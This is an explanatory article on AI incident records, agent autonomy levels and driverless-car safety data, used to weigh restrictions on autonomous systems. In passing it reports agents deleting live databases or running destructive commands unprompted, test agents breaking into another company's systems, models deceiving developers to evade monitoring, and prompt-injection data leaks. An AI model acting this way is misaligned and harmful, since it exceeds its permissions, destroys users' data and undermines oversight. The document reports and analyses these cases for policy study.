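# Whether documented AI failures justify restricting autonomous systems

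## What counts as an AI failure, an autonomous system and a restriction?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now drive taxis, pick out benefit claims for investigation, and write and run computer programs, often without a person checking each step. Some have failed and done damage. Cars have crashed, officials have accused innocent people of fraud based on a computer's score, and software has deleted its users' data or broken into other companies' computers. Researchers, companies and legislators disagree about whether these failures justify legal limits on such systems. Much of the disagreement is about facts and forecasts, but some of it arises because people use "failure", "autonomous" and "restriction" to mean different things.

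### Incidents, near misses and malfunctions

An AI incident, broadly defined, is an event in which an AI system plays a part in harm or near harm to people, property or the environment. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), limits "incident" to harm that has happened and uses "hazard" for events that could plausibly lead to harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, through luck or a working safeguard. It is an incident under the broad definition but only a hazard under the OECD's.

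Legal duties depend on this choice of words. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents", which it defines mainly by harm already done (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026). California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, also covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, provided the deception clearly raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test built to provoke it. A company might therefore have to report to California an event that falls outside the European definition.

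A parcel company's delivery robot could hit a pedestrian through three kinds of failure. If the robot's camera software mistook a dark coat for a shadow, the robot malfunctioned, meaning it behaved in a way its developer or operator did not intend. If a thief took over the controls and rammed a security guard, that was misuse, because a person directed the system to do harm. If the manufacturer built the robot for quiet suburbs but the parcel company sent it into a crowded Christmas market, the robot may have worked as designed, and the fault lies with the people who deployed it. All three collisions are AI incidents, but better software would prevent only the first.

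The AI Act makes a related distinction between a system's provider and its deployer, the organisation that uses it. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) applied this distinction to thousands of recorded incidents and found that existing labels do not always follow it. One database entry lists a group of hackers as "deployers" alongside Meta, whose AI system they had exploited.

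Failures are harder to sort when they involve AI agents, which are autonomous systems built on a language model that use software tools to complete tasks. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of agent failures, records whether the agent itself acted, was the target of an attack, or produced something that a person acted on. It also separates real harm from demonstrations. In July 2025 a coding agent reportedly deleted a company's live database, which was a real loss. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a specially written email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data. Nobody documented harm to a customer, so the registry treats that case only as proof that an attack is possible.

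Most failures have several causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) groups these causes into system factors (design and development choices), contextual factors (such as the tools and web pages an agent can reach) and the agent's own cognitive errors, which come last in the chain. Suppose an agent reads a web page with hidden malicious instructions and sends a user's private data to a stranger. The developer failed to filter the input, someone planted the instructions, and the agent followed them. One observer can call this a malfunction and another an ordinary security lapse, and both would be partly right.

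### Degrees of autonomy

An autonomous system chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Engineers have long graded autonomy by degree. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces this practice to a ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work, and cites the levels of driving automation as evidence that such a scale can serve as a basis for regulation.

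For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without its user's involvement. Their five levels take their names from the user's role:

- **Operator:** the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
- **Collaborator:** user and agent plan and work side by side, and the user can take over at any time.
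- **Consultant:** the agent leads, and asks the user for preferences and expertise.
- **Approver:** the agent turns to the user only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential.
- **Observer:** the user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch, nothing else.

A system at the approver or observer level is plainly autonomous in the sense defined above, while one at the operator level is not. Whether a system at a level in between is autonomous depends on how much it does between consultations.

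What a system is allowed to do matters as well as whether a human must approve its actions, and Feng and colleagues treat it as a separate means of control. An agent that can use only a calculator may run all day unsupervised and do little damage. One that can browse the web, run code and edit files can affect far more, even if it often stops to ask for approval. The time between check-ins also matters, since a system that works for an hour on its own can compound its errors before anyone looks.

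Autonomy is therefore largely a design choice, and a user can change how autonomous the same software is by changing a setting. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks the user to approve every action by default. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that newer users turned off these approvals entirely in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners, so they seem to have replaced approval in advance with watching and stepping in. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand went from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic also used its own model to estimate that, across the company's wider traffic, a person was involved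 in some way in 73% of agents' tool uses and that 0.8% of tool uses were irreversible. These estimates cover one company's customers in a single winter.

Human oversight means that a person can review, correct or stop what a system does. It can fail even when it is formally in place. Feng and colleagues warn that users can lose interest and approve whatever the agent presents. An official who signs off several hundred computer-flagged cases a day is in a similar position. Although the official formally decides each case, the people affected are treated much as they would be by an autonomous system.

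A loss of control is a complete breakdown of oversight, in which a system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot promptly stop it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, uses the term more narrowly, for systems outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, instead grades loss of control on a scale. Its *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) describes three incidents from summer 2026 in which AI models under test took unauthorised actions against real systems, and rates them at Level 2.

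### Kinds of restriction

A restriction is any binding limit on an autonomous system. Claude Code's default approvals do not qualify, because the user can turn them off. The table lists the kinds of restriction from weakest to strongest, with the delivery robots as the example.

| Kind of restriction | What it could mean for the delivery robots |
|---|---|
| Reporting duty | The company must tell a regulator about every collision |
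| Testing or permit | The robots must pass a safety test before they go out |
| Human approval | A remote operator must confirm each road crossing |
| Limits on access or place | The robots must keep off crowded streets |
| Suspension or recall | The company must withdraw the fleet until it has fixed a fault |
| Ban | Nobody may run delivery robots on pavements |

Some laws already require companies to report AI failures. Under the AI Act, a company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and fifteen days in other cases, according to Sidhu and colleagues. SB 53 allows fifteen days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Reports are useful because regulators and other companies can learn from them, though they come too late to stop the accidents they describe. *Designing Incident Reporting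 Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), a review of nine case studies from safety-critical industries, therefore looks at near misses and voluntary channels as well as compulsory reports.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, a bill before the US Congress would go further by requiring AI developers to submit to audits, report critical incidents and publish safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe in a given setting. Feng and colleagues propose a scheme closer to a permit, in which an outside body would test an agent and certify the highest level of autonomy at which it may run. The developer would have to renew the certificate after giving the agent new tools or a new environment. The scheme would become a restriction only if a law required the certificate.

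Requiring a person to approve each action takes more of that person's time as tasks get longer. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of tool uses on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, and suggests that such approval becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Limits on access avoid this problem because they work whether or not anyone is paying attention. For software, the usual limit is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a system's actions from affecting the outside world. Feng and colleagues think that even observer-level agents may be justifiable in a sandbox, as long as the sandbox contains their actions.

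One of the strongest proposed restrictions is a House bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down AI models it considers too dangerous, as Newstex's *From simulation to reality* reports. Such an order would have limited effect on models that developers have published for anyone to download, because, as the *International AI Safety Report* notes, nobody can recall them. Senator Bernie Sanders has gone furthest, with a bill to "ban superintelligence" that 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* lists among the responses to the events of summer 2026.

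The ranking is rough, because a test that no robot could pass amounts to a ban, and a ban on one shopping street may cost a company less than a nationwide permit.

### The argument in three steps

The case for restricting autonomous systems on the strength of past failures has this form:

1. Autonomous systems have failed and caused harm.
2. Similar or worse failures will follow if nothing changes.
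3. A given restriction would prevent enough harm to be worth its cost.

These claims need separate evidence. Any one of them can be false while the others are true, but only if the claim about the restriction is about what it would achieve if the feared failures happened.

If video shows that a remote human driver was steering the robot when it hit the pedestrian, no autonomous system has failed yet. But a walking-pace speed limit may still be worth having if the company is about to let thousands of robots steer themselves with cameras that miss children at dusk, because collisions will follow.

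Alternatively, the robot may have been steering itself and failed to stop because of one batch of bad brakes, which the company has since replaced. The speed limit would have been an easy remedy for repeated accidents of this kind, but they will not recur now that the brakes have been replaced.

Now suppose that the cameras are at fault and the collisions will continue, but the city proposes a ban instead of the speed limit. Suppose also that robots injure two people per million deliveries and delivery vans injure five. A ban that moves a million deliveries from robots to vans would then cause three more injuries. If the speed limit reduced the robots' rate from two to one, it would prevent one injury per million deliveries, though parcels would arrive more slowly. An argument that justifies one restriction can therefore fail to justify another, even when everyone agrees on what failures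 occurred and whether they will continue.

The forecast depends on exposure and the failure rate. Exposure is the amount of use, such as miles driven or tasks run, and the failure rate is failures divided by exposure. If the robots' collisions rise from 4 to 12 a year while deliveries rise from 2 million to 12 million, three times as many people get hit, but the rate halves, from two per million to one. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) add in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw count of incidents also depends on how readily people notice and report them. A rising count alone therefore cannot show that a technology is becoming more dangerous. It may still show that more people are getting hurt, which is reason enough for a city to act if a cheap remedy is available.

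Regulators have to judge future harm and whether a remedy is worthwhile before the evidence is complete. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may lock in rules that do not work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm.

### Two positions

Supporters of restrictions on autonomous systems argue that the recorded failures come from features the systems share, and that worse failures will follow as the systems grow more capable. They conclude that binding limits should be in place before a disaster happens.

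Their opponents hold that each failure has a specific cause that people can find and fix, such as a poor sensor, a missing safeguard or a careless operator. They conclude that rules should deal with those causes, and that limiting autonomy itself would sacrifice benefits for little extra safety.

They differ over the idea of a general threat, the claim that failures arise from features that autonomous AI systems share, so that harm will recur across uses and grow with capability. People who accept this claim tend to see a failure with limited harm as a warning shot, meaning evidence of a much worse failure to come. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) reads an event of July 2026 this way. AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Cotra, who helped to investigate, fears that there may be no equally clear warning before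 it is too late.

Someone can reject the general threat and still want something done about autonomous systems. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, regard the same break-in as primarily a security problem and deny that an out-of-control agent is inherently catastrophic. They prefer to identify particular risks and build defences against each, and they call the risk of cyberattacks urgent. They also want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they favour standards for how those companies govern themselves. Conversely, someone who fears a general threat may oppose a particular ban because it would be unenforceable or would hand the work to less careful developers.

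## What do the public records of AI incidents contain, and what can they not show?

Most public knowledge of AI failures comes from catalogues that volunteers, researchers and the OECD compile, largely from news reports. Companies must report some serious failures to the authorities, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that these duties cover few systems and do not require anyone to publish the reports. People who argue about AI incidents therefore tend to cite the catalogues, whose totals range from a few hundred entries to almost 20,000.

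### How the catalogues work

The AI Incident Database, which began in 2020, collects reports of AI incidents, defined broadly to include near misses. Anyone can submit a report. Most submissions are news articles, though some are court filings, academic articles or social media posts. Editors decide whether a submission describes an incident and group all reports about one event under a single numbered entry. By April 2026 the database had received 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit articles they happen to come across rather than searching systematically, so the contents depend heavily on what a small group of people reads.

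The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* automates the same job. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service gathers more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same occurrence into "events", of which about 1,000 a day concern AI. A small language model discards events that look irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated. The models then label each article separately, and if most of an event's articles describe a hazard, the event is classified as a hazard. Finally, software compares the new entry with the ten most similar old ones and merges any that match. The OECD does not check whether the articles are true.

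The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* takes its incidents from the AI Incident Database and uses a language model to label them by cause, type of risk and severity. The repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a test of eight models against two expert reviewers on ten incidents. After the researchers clarified the instructions, the best model matched the reviewers' agreed answers at least as well as the reviewers had matched each other. But the reviewers often disagreed about severity. Their agreement scored 0.31, on a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, so the tracker's severity ratings are rough at best.

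Kumar and colleagues built the Agent Incident Registry because general databases rarely record how an agent came to fail. They searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, vendors' disclosures and court records, and found 602 candidates. After merging duplicates, they had 487 records, each with a link and a supporting quotation. The registry covers AI agents and some robots and driverless vehicles. It leaves out deepfakes and systems that score or rank people, so a program that wrongly flagged benefit claimants as fraudsters would not appear.

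| Catalogue | Where entries come from | Who sorts them | Latest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Submitted reports, mostly news | Human editors | Entry numbers up to 1618 (July 2026) |
| OECD monitor | News articles | Language models | About 19,533 incidents and hazards (December 2026) |
| MIT tracker | The AI Incident Database | A language model | None of its own |
| Agent Incident Registry | 17 kinds of source | Human curators | 487 records (September 2026) |

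### Why the totals differ so much

In April 2026 Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database. The OECD monitor then held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, about ten times as many entries in total. The gap has since widened. Atherton (2026), an editor of the database, reports in *AI Incident Roundup* that the database added 148 entries from May to July 2026, fewer than two a day. The OECD monitor grew from about 18,935 entries to about 19,533 in the three weeks to 1 December, or roughly 28 a day.

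Hazards made up more than a third of the monitor's April total, and its models apply that label broadly. The hazards dated 1 December 2026 include a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre into orbit, listed because it might create space debris, and a credit agency's estimate of how AI could affect company ratings. No AI system had failed in either case. Some entries labelled as incidents also have little to do with malfunction or misuse. One concerns farmland lost to data centres, and another concerns an airline that cut 850 jobs while outsourcing work and adopting AI.

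The monitor also splits single events into several entries. It adds articles to an event for only four days, so coverage of a lawsuit or long investigation months later may appear as a new event. It can also group articles wrongly within a single day. An attack on Canadian government networks seems to account for one entry dated 1 December and half of another, which combines it with a British test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated network.

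Mengesha and colleagues measured the effect of such splitting when they searched both catalogues for cases in which chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm in the United States. The OECD monitor had 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem. In the AI Incident Database, by contrast, 12 matching entries for 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm, nearly all of them from two entries about broad patterns of chatbot behaviour. Since several entries can describe the same event and one entry can cover many thousands of events, neither catalogue's total is the number of failures.

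### How much is fraud, and how much is failure?

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses the AI Incident Database because its yearly series is steadier. The report gives 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%. Every year before 2022 had fewer than 100.

Much of the recent material concerns people who use AI to deceive others. In the MIT tracker, malicious actors account for 35% of all incidents and 57% of those reported in 2025, while failures and limitations of the AI systems themselves account for 22% of all incidents. Of the 426 malicious cases, 329 involve fraud, scams or targeted manipulation, about 27% of all incidents in the database. A separate count by the website Cybernews, reported by TechRound, found deepfakes in 179 of 346 incidents from 2025. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that since 2023, incidents involving deepfake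 video have outnumbered those involving driverless cars, facial recognition and content moderation combined.

These figures weaken any argument for limiting autonomous systems that rests on the rising total alone. For example, a scammer who clones a grandson's voice and calls his grandmother directs every step, so a limit on what AI may do unsupervised would not stop the call.

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) examined a random sample of 200 entries from the same database and suggests a larger role for system failure. AI errors, malfunctions or bias played a part in 89 of them, and most of the sample involved unintentional harm, but the MIT AI Risk Repository labels about half of all entries as intentional. The sorting rules explain part of the difference. Hoffmann allowed an incident to have several causes, counted bias as a failure, and treated borderline cases as unintentional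 unless there was evidence otherwise. The MIT tracker assigns each incident to one type of risk and has a separate type for discrimination. Published percentages can therefore be used to support describing AI incidents as mainly a crime problem or mainly an engineering problem.

Atherton's groupings allow a rough estimate of how many incidents involved autonomous action, though neither breakdown counts them separately. Of the 148 entries from May to July 2026, 18 fall under physical autonomy and robotics and 11 under agents and cybersecurity, together about a fifth. In Atherton's previous batch of 109, seven concerned physical systems and seven concerned agents or other software that acted inside files, databases and similar systems, together about an eighth. The boundaries between groups are loose. The physical group includes an earthquake warning service that failed to send urgent alerts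 and a navigation system that led a bus to a low bridge, while Discord's automated moderation, which reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake, appears under institutional decisions.

The Agent Incident Registry has 487 records, and the agent itself acted in 380 of them. But 285 of the records describe reported security flaws or attacks that researchers demonstrated, and only five of these involved real harm. Another 110 describe real-world attacks or attempted attacks. The remaining 92 describe failures with no attacker, and 87 of them did real harm. These 92 records are the closest thing in the catalogues to a list of autonomous systems failing on their own.

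### What distorts the counts

Atherton told Booth that the rise in recorded incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI. The themes that interest journalists also change. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts coverage into 14 themes and finds that some are growing as a share of the total while others fluctuate or decline.

An editor's own project can produce a sudden cluster of entries. In the May to July batch, 14 of the 25 entries on political manipulation concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people, because Atherton noticed reports of fake videos around its election and then searched back through the local press. The events were real and international media had mostly ignored them, but the cluster does not show that Kosovo had more of them than other countries did.

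Events can also take years to enter the database. The same batch includes a wrongful arrest from 2021, and several notable agent incidents from late July 2026 missed its cutoff. Yearly totals therefore keep changing. Cybernews found 346 incidents for 2025, while Stanford HAI later gave 362. Batch size is an even poorer guide to what happened in the months a batch covers. The three batches up to July 2026 had 108, 109 and 148 entries, but the last increase came partly from older cases that the editors worked through.

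Other biases make the counts too low. Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages between a harm and a database entry. Someone must notice the harm, recognise that AI played a part, record it and get the record to somebody who will publicise it. The people running the database must then find the report and judge it to be in scope. If four out of five incidents passed each stage, only about a quarter would reach the database (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). The real proportions are unknown and differ greatly by type of harm. A robotaxi that kills someone in San Francisco will almost certainly get an entry, but a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country with few reporters may never get one, because no single applicant can see the pattern.

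Business surveys provide a partial check on the public records without relying on news coverage. In a survey by Stanford HAI and McKinsey, 8% of organisations reported an AI incident in 2024 and again in 2025. Among those that did, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. If roughly 8% of the world's companies had incidents, the true number would be far above the 362 recorded, although many would be too minor for newspapers to report.

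The Agent Incident Registry also has biases. One security researcher's website supplied 75 of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, and excluding that site raises the share with real harm from 24% to 31%. Companies that disclose their flaws appear more often than those that don't, and reports rarely include cases where safeguards worked. Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest they acknowledge.

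### From a count to a rate

The number of recorded incidents is the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = exposure × failure rate × share of failures recorded

The count rose by 55% from 2024 to 2025. If use of AI doubled over the same period and the share recorded stayed the same, the failure rate changed by a factor of 1.55 ÷ 2, or about 0.78. Incidents per unit of use then fell by about 22%, although more people were harmed. Other assumptions give very different answers:

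| Use of AI | Share of failures recorded | Implied failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Up 55% |
| Up 20% | Unchanged | Up 29% |
| Doubled | Unchanged | Down 22% |
| Doubled | Up by half | Down 48% |
| Doubled | Down by a third | Up 17% |

The database does not contain the information needed to tell which row is correct. Media interest and editors' methods have both changed, so a doubling of reports may not mean that failures doubled. It would if journalists always caught the same share of failures, such as one in ten.

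"Use of AI" is also too broad a measure of exposure. Twice as many chatbot conversations would not make delivery robots hit bus shelters more often. A meaningful rate divides the number of failures of one kind by the amount of the activity that can cause them, such as crashes per mile for driverless cars or unauthorised actions per task for agents.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate such a rate for chatbot conversations about suicide and self-harm. They started with the number of people in the United States who use chatbots each week. They then applied OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and its figures for how often ChatGPT responded badly. On these assumptions, these conversations rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and those in which the chatbot responded badly rose from about 2.4 million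 to 4 million. The failure rate fell from 60% to 33%, but the number of failures grew by two-thirds. The same estimates could therefore truthfully be cited by a company as evidence of progress or by a regulator as evidence of a growing problem.

The estimate is fragile because it applies one company's figures about its own product to every chatbot. When Mengesha and colleagues simulated the uncertainty, use rose and the failure rate fell in 59% of runs. Both rose in 10%, and the rest were inconclusive.

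The OECD instead compares incidents with total news coverage of AI. According to its monitor's home page, incidents have "gone down as a share of all AI news", while a conference talk on the monitor, *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), describes the share as stable. Either trend suggests that growing coverage of AI in general could explain the rise in reported incidents. Neither shows that AI has become safer, because the amount of AI news is a poor measure of how much AI is used. If newspapers doubled their coverage of AI companies' stock prices, incidents would make up a smaller share of AI news even if the systems behaved the same.

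Readers can also mistake a percentage of catalogue entries for a failure rate. In the Agent Incident Registry, 54% of the records about fully autonomous generative agents involve real harm, compared with 8% where a person had to approve important actions. But 23 of the 25 records with approval are reported flaws or research demonstrations, which hardly ever involve real harm, while more than half of the fully autonomous records come from real attacks and accidents. When Kumar and colleagues recalculated the figures for the whole registry as if every level of autonomy had the same mix of sources, the gap almost vanished, with 45% for fully autonomous systems and 41% for those that needed approval. Even these figures are based on very few real events with approval in place, so the registry cannot show whether approval prevents harm.

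### What the records can establish

One well-documented incident can show that a kind of failure is possible, and similar incidents involving different developers make it hard to blame a single product. Atherton's February to April 2026 roundup lists agents from Anthropic, Google and Cursor that reportedly deleted a company's production systems, a disk drive, 15 years of family photographs and another company's live database. These cases don't show whether agents delete the wrong thing once in a thousand tasks or once in a hundred million. They are still a good reason for anyone who gives an agent access to important files to keep a backup it cannot reach.

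Detailed entries can also show how harm happened, including harm that no test of the software would have caught. Hoffmann describes a gunfire detector that Chicago's police began using in 2016. A later evaluation found that it sent officers out about 70 times a day, twice as many dispatches as before. Officers then took longer to reach emergency callers. The detector could cause this delay without malfunctioning, and a more accurate microphone would not necessarily have fixed it. The police would have had to change how they responded to alerts or hire more officers.

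Developers can use the same kind of detail to find gaps in their safety tests. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests in which an attacker hides an instruction in material that an AI agent reads. None of the registry's 92 failures without an attacker fits that pattern. In some of them, agents ran destructive commands or published material without being told to. An agent could pass every InjecAgent test and still wipe a customer's database during ordinary use. Developers can write tests for that danger without knowing how common it is.

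## How do driverless cars' failures compare with human driving?

Driverless cars offer the best chance to calculate a failure rate for AI rather than just count failures. Since 2021, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. Waymo, which leads the US market for driverless taxis, also publishes how many miles its cars drive, and police records supply a human crash rate for the same cities. By that measure, Waymo's cars injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do. But the two crashes that most damaged public confidence in driverless cars involved Uber and Cruise.

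### The Uber crash of 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with an experimental driving system, and a safety driver sat at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

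| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The label switched repeatedly between "other" and "vehicle" |
| 2.6 | The label changed to "bicycle" |
| 1.5 | The label changed back to "other", and the software planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | The label changed to "bicycle", now directly ahead, and a one-second delay on braking began |
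| 0.2 | The delay ended, an alarm sounded and the car began to slow gently |
| 0.02 | The safety driver took the wheel |

The car was travelling at about 44 mph when it detected Herzberg, and could have stopped in roughly three seconds. It didn't stop because each time the software relabelled her, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, which it needed to predict her path. It treated any object labelled "other" as stationary. It also wasn't programmed to account for pedestrians crossing the road away from a crossing, so it could predict her path only by tracking her continuously as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

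Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. During the delay, the software checked the hazard but did not alert the safety driver. When the delay ended, the car could no longer avoid the collision, and Uber had designed the system not to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. If the car had braked at the system's limit from 1.2 seconds before impact, and the brakes had reached full force at once, it would have slowed from 43 mph to about 17 mph and reached Herzberg nearly half a second later. Police calculated that she needed to walk only 2.1 more feet to get clear (Macrae, 2022, *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*), which takes about half a second.

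The safety driver was streaming a television show on a phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up again one second before it. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the impact, and named the driver's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut each car's crew from two people to one. Uber filmed its drivers but rarely checked the footage.

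Uber later corrected most of these faults. It changed the software to keep an object's history when the object's label changed, and to brake hard even if that could only make a crash less severe. It switched Volvo's emergency braking back on and put a second person in each car. The distraction is harder to treat as one person's lapse, because the NTSB describes it as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine when they rarely have to intervene.

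### The Cruise crash of 2023

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet at roughly 7 mph. Almost any human driver would have known that someone was under the car, or got out to look.

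Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars, said that Cruise had not disclosed it at their first meeting either. A law firm hired by Cruise found that employees had tried to play officials the full video over a poor internet connection, but had not mentioned the dragging aloud. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, citing the danger to the public and the incomplete account.

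Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country and recalled 950 cars for a software update that would keep them still after a similar collision. It later paid a $1.5 million civil penalty over its reports to NHTSA, and a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting it had submitted a false one. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024, citing the time and money needed to expand it. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) names this crash and Uber's as the two that were enough to shut down driverless programmes, but warns that they may not be typical.

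The false report did more lasting damage than the software error, which took weeks to correct. A regulator that learns about crashes mainly from the company involved cannot judge a fix if the company leaves out what went wrong.

### When a person is supposed to be watching

Most automated driving on public roads still requires a human driver. A Level 2 system steers and brakes, but a person must watch constantly. A Level 4 system does all the driving under certain conditions without supervision. Waymo's taxis are Level 4, while Tesla's Autopilot and the "Full Self-Driving" software in its customers' cars are Level 2.

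Relying on a human to supervise the car brings its own dangers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, explains in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that watching a machine is monotonous, so people's attention fades, and that many drivers trust the technology too much. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove under the side of a truck, killing the Tesla's driver. Macrae notes that another Tesla did the same in 2019. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen their warnings to inattentive drivers, and four months later NHTSA began investigating whether the recall had worked.

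By February 2026 Tesla's customers had driven more than 8 billion miles with Full Self-Driving, according to Stocktwits' *Alphabet's Waymo Breaches Fresh Milestone*. That is far more than Waymo's total, but Tesla's customers were supervising the software and could correct its mistakes. If the software made a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and drivers caught 99 out of 100, there would be one crash per million miles, compared with a hundred if no one were supervising. Tesla began running a few taxis without supervisors in Austin only in January, and its customers' miles cannot show how safe those taxis are.

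### Waymo's record per mile

By the end of June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death. The detailed rates on Waymo's safety page cover the first 220.6 million miles, up to March 2026:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
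|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | 94% |

Waymo's charts include 95% confidence intervals, which show how much chance could have shifted the results. The published figures imply about 156 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 863, and three serious crashes where they would have had 50. A standard calculation for counts of this size, which treats the human rate as exact, puts the true reduction between 79% and 85% for injury crashes and between 83% and 99% for serious ones. The second range is wider because it is based on only three crashes. Deaths are even rarer, and Waymo has not driven enough miles to establish a death rate.

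Waymo's researchers build the human benchmark from police records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the counties where the taxis operate. They exclude freeways and give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, since busy streets have more crashes. They also raise the human injury rate because NHTSA estimates that people never report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 73%. The researchers cannot match the time of day, although crashes are more common late at night.

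Waymo has a stake in the outcome, though its methods have appeared in peer-reviewed journals. Teoh and colleagues, who work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reached a similar conclusion using a different method. They read the reports of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. Waymo had 64 crashes that met this standard over about 50 million driverless miles. Smart Cities Dive reports the rate as 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, or 68% fewer. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, almost exactly Waymo's own figure.

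The IIHS found that driverless cars had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin they had a 4% higher crash rate, based on a small sample. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures differ partly because the IIHS also counted crashes without injuries, and part of the difference may come from the benchmark. The IIHS used human crash rates for the whole urban area, while Waymo gave more weight to the streets its taxis use. The human injury rate Waymo uses for San Francisco is more than three times the one it uses for Phoenix. Even if the San Francisco rate were twice as high as it should be, Waymo's cars would still have about 80% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers.

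The average for human drivers includes people in old cars without modern safety equipment, so drivers of new cars might be a fairer comparison. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re made both comparisons using liability claims over 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest models. Newer equipment therefore explains very little of the difference.

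### Objections to the comparison

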